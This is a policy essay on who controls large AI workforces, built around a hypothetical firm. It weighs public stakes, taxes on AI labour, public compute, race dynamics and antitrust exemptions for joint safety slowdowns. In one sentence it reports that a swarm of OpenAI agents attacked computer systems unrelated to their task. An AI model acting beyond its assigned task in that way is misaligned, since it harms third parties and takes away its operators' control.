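Suppose the example firm's founder has 53 per cent of the votes, as in the earlier calculation. The firm makes about $80 billion a year after paying to train its model but before the other expenses of its 30 businesses. A public fund with half the shares would have a claim on about $40 billion of that.

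If the fund's shares carried no votes, the founder would keep 53 per cent of the votes and direct the firm's 60 million AI workers as before. The fund's income would also depend on the founder, whose board could spend all the profit on chips and pay no dividend.

If the fund's shares carried votes, the founder's share of the vote would fall to 26 per cent and the fund would hold 50 per cent. Even with every other shareholder's support, the founder could only tie with the commission. The commission would need only one other shareholder's support to replace the board, and the new board could appoint a new chief executive.

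A public body could also have control over AI developers without receiving income from them. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI plan of Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, supports the Sanders bill but would go further on control. It would give public appointees or elected members a majority of board seats at frontier developers.

| Arrangement | Public share of dividends | Founder's votes | Final say over the 60 million AI workers |
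|---|---|---|---|
| No public stake | None | 53% | Founder |
| Half the shares, without votes | 50% | 53% | Founder |
| Half the shares, with votes | 50% | 26% | Commission plus any one ally |
| Majority of board seats, no shares | None | 53% | Public directors |

However, the Sanders bill would split up the example firm. Within 90 days, an AI company would have to give up every other kind of business, and the fund would take its half only from the AI company. The 30 businesses would become separate firms that rented their 15 million AI workers from the AI company. They could not share directors with it, but the bill does not clearly stop one person from owning shares in both. The founder could therefore keep 53 per cent of the votes in the 30 businesses and continue directing those 15 million workers, while the commission would gain votes only in the AI company.

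A developer that did not rent out its AI might not meet the $200 million test, which counts receipts from AI. A company that used its AI workers only to sell insurance, for example, might have no such receipts.

### Public stakes that bring income only

The Trump administration has taken stakes in companies more for profit than for control. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, a 9.9 per cent stake. Quartz reports that $5.7 billion of the price came from grants the government had already awarded Intel. The government took no board seat and no part in running the company, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes similar stakes in mining and quantum computing companies.

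The US government may take stakes in AI developers next. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relays a July report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Trump has since ruled out nationalising the leading developers, but said "I might" about taking stakes in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration deny having discussed a stake. A 5 per cent holding would give the government very little voting power, but a government that also buys from a company and regulates it has other ways to influence it.

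OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund, which AI companies would help start. The fund would invest in both AI developers and businesses that adopt AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens, according to Brave New Coin. A person familiar with the matter told ArcaMax that OpenAI's chief executive had suggested something similar to the administration in early 2025, with AI companies donating shares.

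Such a fund would spread its money too widely to have much influence over any one company, so the people who direct AI workers now would continue to do so. Its value to citizens would depend mostly on how much the companies put in. Tech Policy Press dismisses the whole paper as a "policymercial", or marketing presented as policy. That seems harsh on the fund, since similar ones already operate in Alaska and Norway, but a company that proposes to share its profits without naming an amount has not yet committed any money.

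### Objections and replies

The legal objection to the Sanders bill is that it would take private property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the law professor Ilya Somin's argument that the transfer would still be a taking even if it were called a tax. The bill's defenders can answer that Congress has wide power to tax and that shareholders would keep their existing shares. But in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop, even though it described the requirement as a way to keep the market orderly. A tax payable only in stock looks similar. An ordinary tax on profits, paid in money, would be much safer in court.

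Supporters compare the fund to Norway's and Alaska's oil funds. Cato's Tad DeHaven, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil. Sanders answers that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art and computer code. That is a fair reason for the companies to owe somebody money, but a weaker reason for them to owe it to the US Treasury, since many of the people who made these works are alive, hold copyrights and live in other countries.

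Huddleston and DeHaven also warn that a regulator that owns part of a company may go easy on it. If the government fined a company $10 billion, a fund with half the shares would bear $5 billion of the cost. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have a reason never to let these companies fail. The bill forbids the fund to rescue a failing company, though a later Congress could find the money elsewhere. The bill also requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter, and bars commissioners from owning AI shares or working for an AI company for five years after they leave.

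The American Action Forum's objection, the most important one for AI labour, is that the same commission would name directors at every large developer, even though antitrust law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors. If the bill covered all four companies in the example firm's country, the commission would hold half the votes at the companies that control nearly all of the country's 100 million AI workers, a wider reach than the founder had. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating competitors, but the directors it named would all be pursuing the same goals, so it would be hard to tell whether they were coordinating or simply agreed.

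Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance has said Trump likes the idea of a public stake but prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. The principle has backers in both parties, though they disagree about whether the public's stake should carry votes. A stake without votes avoids most of the objections about political control, but it also leaves the founder's control unchanged.

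### Taxes on AI labour and compute

A tax gives the public income but no say in the company. It may also shrink the AI workforce, depending on what the government taxes.

If customers respond to prices as in the earlier example of separating clouds from models, a tax of $500 on every rented worker raises the firm's most profitable price from $6,000 to $6,250. Customers then rent 33.75 million workers, a quarter fewer. A tax of 37.5 per cent on the rental profit would raise the same revenue, but the firm would keep its price at $6,000, because the price that earns the most before this tax also earns the most after it.

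| Tax | Price | Rented workers | Internal workers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | 45 million | 15 million | None |
| $500 on each rented worker | $6,250 | 33.75 million | 15 million or more | $16.9 billion |
| $500 on the compute of every worker | $6,250 | 33.75 million | 15 million | $24.4 billion |
| 37.5% of rental profit | $6,000 | 45 million | 15 million | $16.9 billion |

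The tax on rented workers, which resembles the one in Casar's bill, has the worst effect on who directs the AI workers. It frees enough chips to run 11 million of them, and the founder could use those chips internally without owing any tax. A tax on compute removes that incentive but would not shrink the internal workforce much. Each internal worker earns the firm about $3,000 a year after running costs, so the tax would have to exceed that before the founder lost money by keeping one. AI workers that lobby legislators earn nothing directly, and the founder would keep them for as long as the influence seemed worth the cost. A tax of $3,000 per worker would raise the annual cost of a million of them from $5 billion to $8 billion.

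A legislature that wanted to reduce the largest AI workforces could tax compute above some amount at a higher rate. That would act like a soft cap, and the founder could try to avoid it in the same ways as a hard cap, for instance by dividing the chips among affiliates.

A tax on profits may collect little from a developer that spends everything it earns on research and new chips, even while its AI workforce doubles. OpenAI's paper includes higher taxes on capital gains and on companies' AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Owners would at least pay a capital gains tax when they sold their shares.

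### When AI could pay for a broad payout

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to become before a government could fund a large payment to everyone from the income it generates. The model divides the economy into tasks that machines can do and tasks that need people. The threshold is

*γ*\* = (*b* / (*Θ* × (1 − *c*) × *R*))^*σ*

Here *γ*\* is the productivity, relative to automation before AI, that AI must reach on the tasks it can do, and *b* is the payout as a share of national income. The public captures a share *Θ* of AI income through taxes or ownership, after operating and compliance costs take a share *c*. *R* is the share of national income that automated capital initially earned, and *σ* measures how easily one task can replace another.

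Nayebi sets the payout at 11 per cent of national income, or $12,000 a year for each American adult. To fund this with 14.5 per cent public capture, *c* at 60 per cent and *σ* at 0.66, AI would need to be 5.6 times as productive. Raising public capture to one third lowers the requirement to 3.2 times. Further increases help less, which Nayebi takes as a reason not to nationalise the companies outright.

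The figure of 5.6 cannot be right, though. If the public gets 14.5 per cent of the 40 per cent left after costs, a payout of 11 per cent requires AI income of

0.11 / (0.145 × 0.4) = 1.9

or 190 per cent of national income, and no part of the economy can earn more than the whole. At one-third capture the answer is 83 per cent, which is possible but would leave very little for anyone else. A payout of 5 per cent at one-third capture needs 38 per cent, which is at least imaginable. The sound lesson is that at today's rates of capture no improvement in AI would pay for the larger payout, so the public would need a bigger share.

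The model also covers concentrated markets, where companies with market power earn extra profit that the government can tax, so the threshold falls as the concentration index rises. With Nayebi's other assumptions, splitting the example firm in two would lower the index from 4,200 to 2,400 and raise the threshold from about 4.7 to 5.1. These numbers have the same fault, but the direction makes sense. Nayebi adds that concentration also makes customers dependent on a few suppliers and keeps new companies out, and that making the payout easier does not necessarily make the country better off.

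Taking a share of a monopoly's profit could be a poor bargain compared with competition. In the rental market example, the firm makes $45 billion by charging $6,000 per AI worker, and a government that captured a third of that profit would get $15 billion. If competition cut the price to $5,000, customers would rent 90 million AI workers and be $67.5 billion better off. The government would lose its $15 billion, but it could tax some of the customers' gain.

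Public ownership can increase the public's share of profits without high taxes. Nayebi cites Singapore, whose government may spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on its invested reserves. Abu Dhabi also relies on large state investment funds, and federal company tax in the United Arab Emirates is only 9 per cent.

### Public compute as another owner

A government can also build its own AI workforce instead of claiming part of a private one. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to one H100. The government pays for the machine, and researchers who win time on it decide what to run. At the ratio of AI workers to compute that Epoch used for OpenAI, it could run about 80,000 AI workers. OpenAI used about 320 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The European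 Union plans larger sites, with €20 billion for "gigafactories" of around 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip matched an H100, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17 of these sites.

A public owner with 10 million AI workers in the example firm's country would cost about $50 billion a year to run. It would reduce the firm's share from 60 to 55 per cent and the index from 4,200 to about 3,550. To bring the firm down to 30 per cent, the state would need 100 million AI workers, at $500 billion a year. A smaller public service could still help customers. If it rented out AI workers at cost, it would put downward pressure on the firm's $6,000 price, and an insurer that the firm cut off could rent from the public service instead.

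A government that owns chips also needs a model to run on them. It could use an open model, license a private one or train its own. Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open model, in September 2025. Its largest version took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, too few for it to count as an AI service under the Sanders bill. If the government licensed a private model, the developer could withdraw it unless the licence let the government keep its copy.

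The state would still have to decide who could use the AI workers, which is a form of power. It could hand that decision to residents by issuing each of them a voucher for computing time. Unlike a dividend, which gives people income from AI labour, a voucher would let them direct some of that labour. If 340 million people shared 10 million AI workers equally, each could use one for about 11 days a year. About 34 million people would have to pool their vouchers to match the million AI workers in the founder's lobbying campaign.

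## Whether spreading AI labour makes AI less safe or a country weaker

If a court divided the example firm, or a government built a public rival to it, more organisations could run large AI workforces. Some people who worry about AI think this could do more harm than leaving the founder alone. Leading developers used part of this reasoning in 2026, when they asked for relief from antitrust law so that they could slow down together.

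### More rivals and less care

Testing a model properly takes time, and a developer that does it may lose its lead. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns of a race to the bottom, in which every developer might prefer a slower pace but none wants to slow down alone.

Suppose a thorough test would delay the example firm's next model by two months, and each of its three rivals has an independent 10 per cent chance of overtaking it in that time. The chance that at least one does is

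1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent

A court-ordered split would add a more dangerous rival. Both halves would start with the same model and equally good staff, so each might have an even chance of overtaking the other during a delay. The chance of losing the lead would then be

1 − 0.9³ × 0.5 = 64 per cent

and managers would have a much stronger reason to skip the test. Felstead cites a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which extra teams, and more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely.

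Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that the pressure is real. In November 2026 Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to investors and the race between developers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines that self-improving AI might need only six more generations of Anthropic's models to become dangerous. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for waits of 60 to 90 days.

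This is a good argument against creating more frontier developers, but control of AI workers can spread without new developers. Selling the example firm's 30 businesses to separate owners would leave the same four companies racing to train models.

A developer without rivals might not be careful either. Staff who objected to its methods could not move to another developer, and nobody could compare its tests with a competitor's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits who chose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies take more interest in the practice. This can happen only where there are several employers. It is Anthropic's own account of its influence, though, and Amodei accepts that being ahead strengthens that influence but also speeds up the whole field.

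A rule that bound every developer would reduce the haste more directly. If all the example firm's rivals had to run the same two-month test, the firm would lose little by running it too, whether it had three rivals or four. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

### More holders and more misuse

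Each additional AI developer raises the chance that at least one will have weak safeguards. Amodei points out that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer chose and how well the developer tested them. If three developers have good safeguards and a fourth does not, criminals will go to the fourth.

The danger is greatest when more organisations hold the model file itself, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. If a court split the example firm and gave each half a copy, or ordered the firm to license its model to several rivals, thieves would have more places to steal it from.

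But misuse can happen even with a single developer. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported in September 2026 that criminals and state-backed groups had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. If one company supplied every AI worker in the country, it would still have the same customers to check. Control can also be spread by renting out AI workers, which lets thousands of customers set tasks while only a few developers hold the model files.

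Having fewer holders also does nothing to stop the holders themselves from misusing AI. A founder who can order a version without safeguards could do more damage than most criminals, and would not need to steal it.

More holders can mean more defenders as well. This helps most with software, because a bank with good AI workers may repair a flaw before a thief finds it. It helps less with biology, where a new vaccine takes months and a single attack might be enough to cause great harm. There is therefore a strong case for letting very few people use models with dangerous biological skills. But an AI worker that handles insurance claims does not need those skills, so a law could restrict access to them without limiting how many firms supply AI labour.

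### A divided country and a foreign rival

Suppose the example firm has 60 units of compute, its domestic rivals have 40 between them, and a foreign developer has 40. The firm can train a larger model than the foreign developer. If a court splits the firm in half, each half has 30 units and the foreign developer takes the lead. That lead might become permanent if the best model helps to build the next one, and it could bring military advantages.

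Amodei uses a version of this argument against stopping AI development, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". President Trump has cited the rivalry with China to argue against regulation in general. In a September post linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), he wrote that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI".

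After the split, though, the country still has 100 units of compute and the foreign developer has 40. The split weakens the country only if one very large training run matters more than the total work its AI can do. In that case, the government could arrange for the two halves to train a model together for defence.

The AT&T case offers mixed evidence. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop it, because the armed forces depended on the company's network. The break-up went ahead and the network kept working. But AT&T's equipment business, by then called Lucent, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and no American company now ranks among the largest makers of mobile network equipment. The break-up may have had little to do with this, since much else happened in those decades.

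Barrett calls the argument about China a "canard", but that is too dismissive when a remedy would destroy capacity. Shutting down AI workers to meet a cap would destroy it, but selling the 30 businesses would not necessarily do so. A government can also protect its country's lead through export controls on chips, which Amodei supports, regardless of how many companies the country has.

### When a limit on companies strengthens the government

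A regulatory tool that takes AI workers away from a founder may give control of them to a head of state, who already commands an army. The risk varies by tool.

| Tool | What officials could decide | Risk of concentrating power in government |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered break-up | Whether to sue, though a judge decides the outcome | Low |
| Separation of businesses, or a fixed cap | How to measure, and who gets a waiver | Low if waivers are rare |
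| Permits, or a power to block models | Which companies may train or release a model | High if the grounds are vague |
| Public compute | What the state's own AI workers do | Depends on its size and who gets time on it |
| Public shares with votes | Who runs each large developer | Highest |

Voting shares carry the most risk because they apply to every large developer at once. A president could grant permits only in return for favours, such as a version of the model that obeyed the president's staff.

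Blocking a dangerous model requires judgement, so Congress could not remove all discretion from such a law. Besides requiring published reasons and allowing appeals, Congress could make each order expire unless the agency renewed it. It could also keep the power to block models away from the officials who buy AI for the army. Fixed ownership rules need fewer of these safeguards, an advantage that supporters of structural separation could emphasise more.

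### The request for an antitrust exemption

Developers say that antitrust law discourages them from cooperating on safety. Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts judge most agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason", but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any harm. A joint delay in releasing models could look like an agreement to limit output. Price-fixers can go to prison for up to 10 years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

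A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Developers defending an agreement to slow down would be making a similar argument.

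Felstead adds that the possibility of an investigation may deter companies even from lawful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what the law allowed.

Senators tried to go further, and earlier in 2026 they secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies themselves asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption, which would let them slow development together. In general, a narrow exemption might let developers exchange warnings and test results while each still chose its own release dates, whereas a broad one would let them choose those dates together.

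Amodei (2026) makes the case for the wider version in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Amodei was mainly worried that AI was speeding up the development of more AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The essay proposes that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and notes that some of this would need government support for legal reasons. Congress could slow all developers down by law, but *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also by Amodei, describes politics as very slow.

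Opposition came quickly. On 15 September Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Two Senate Republicans also criticised the proposed exemption that day (Mark 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*). Critics of large companies distrusted it too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks.

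Their suspicion is reasonable because a joint delay can be very profitable. If all four companies held back their next models for 90 days, the example firm would earn about $11 billion from its rented AI workers after running costs, without the risk of losing customers to a rival's better model. A court could not easily tell how much of the firm's motive was safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using joint research on exhaust fumes to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

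No exemption for a joint slowdown appears to have become law since then. In November, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, collected the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be trusted to avoid the risks themselves.

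### What companies may already agree on

Much useful cooperation is probably lawful now. The table takes its examples from Felstead and rates their legal risk by ordinary antitrust principles.

| Agreement | What the companies would do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 | Low |
| Incident sharing | Report failures and near misses to one another | Low if reports omit business plans |
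| Technical standards | Agree on how to test models and report the results | Low if newcomers can take part |
| Pooled compute | Share chips for safety work | Moderate |
| Joint pause | Stop development when a model crosses a danger threshold | High |

Six large companies already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that pays for safety research and has had an agreement on sharing information since March 2025. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

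One existing law protects joint research. If companies notify the government of a research venture, a court must judge it by its effects, and the companies would owe injured parties only their actual losses instead of three times as much. But this protection excludes agreements about selling products, so it would not cover an agreement to delay releases.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue over it. The department answers in a business review letter, a process that several of the Chamber's experts recommended. A favourable letter gives some reassurance, but a customer can still sue.

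A joint pause might be possible under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it for AI, the government would have to connect the pause to national defence. Officials would also gain a large say in what every developer did, which brings back the risk of concentrating power in government.

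### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a law on frontier developers. It would require them to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. It would also limit how soon a new model could help build the next one, and let the government block training that looked too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause.

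A statute like this would not need an antitrust exemption, because if it required each developer to wait 60 days, the companies would each comply separately and would have nothing to agree on.

Critics still suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, applied the term to the November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) found little enthusiasm outside Anthropic for Amodei's outline.

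The charge fits some parts of the outline better than others. Audits and evaluators, like a licence, would cost a small developer more per AI worker than a large one. But if Congress copies Anthropic's version of the waiting period, which applies only to models that advance the frontier, a follower could keep working while the leader waited. Trump has suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders, which is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's fear that it would protect them.

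Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), so some version of the outline may get a hearing. The outline would do little to limit the size of an AI workforce. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research on more capable models, so under the same rule the example firm's founder could assign a new model to lobbying on the first day. The evaluators might help more, because they could see what internal AI workers were doing if the law let them look beyond safety.

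### Cooperation without a joint workforce

Most safety work does not require developers to agree on how many AI workers to run or what those workers should do. Problems arise when developers make business decisions together. If the four companies in the example firm's country jointly chose their release dates, they would be acting as a monopoly in that respect, even though the index for AI labour would still be 4,200.

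An exemption could therefore cover test methods, failures and warnings of attacks, but not prices, customers, release dates or plans to buy chips. In the 2013 model that Felstead cites, teams that know more about one another's progress take greater risks, so a developer should report what went wrong without revealing how close it is to its next AI system.

If a danger called for a delay, the companies could profit from it, so an agency or a court should order it on published grounds. The delay would also have to cover internal use, or a company's founder could keep using better AI workers than customers could rent.

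A shared pool of chips for safety tests would need its own limits. If each of the four companies gave 1 per cent of its capacity, the pool could run a million AI workers, as many as in the founder's lobbying campaign. An independent operator would have to run the pool, keep logs and refuse any work other than safety tests.

Newcomers would need a right to join the cooperation on equal terms. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against a plastic alternative, which they claimed was unsafe. Large AI developers could similarly block a small rival's cheaper way of making models safe. Congress could also let the antitrust exemption expire after two years, so that the companies would have to show what their cooperation had achieved before getting another.
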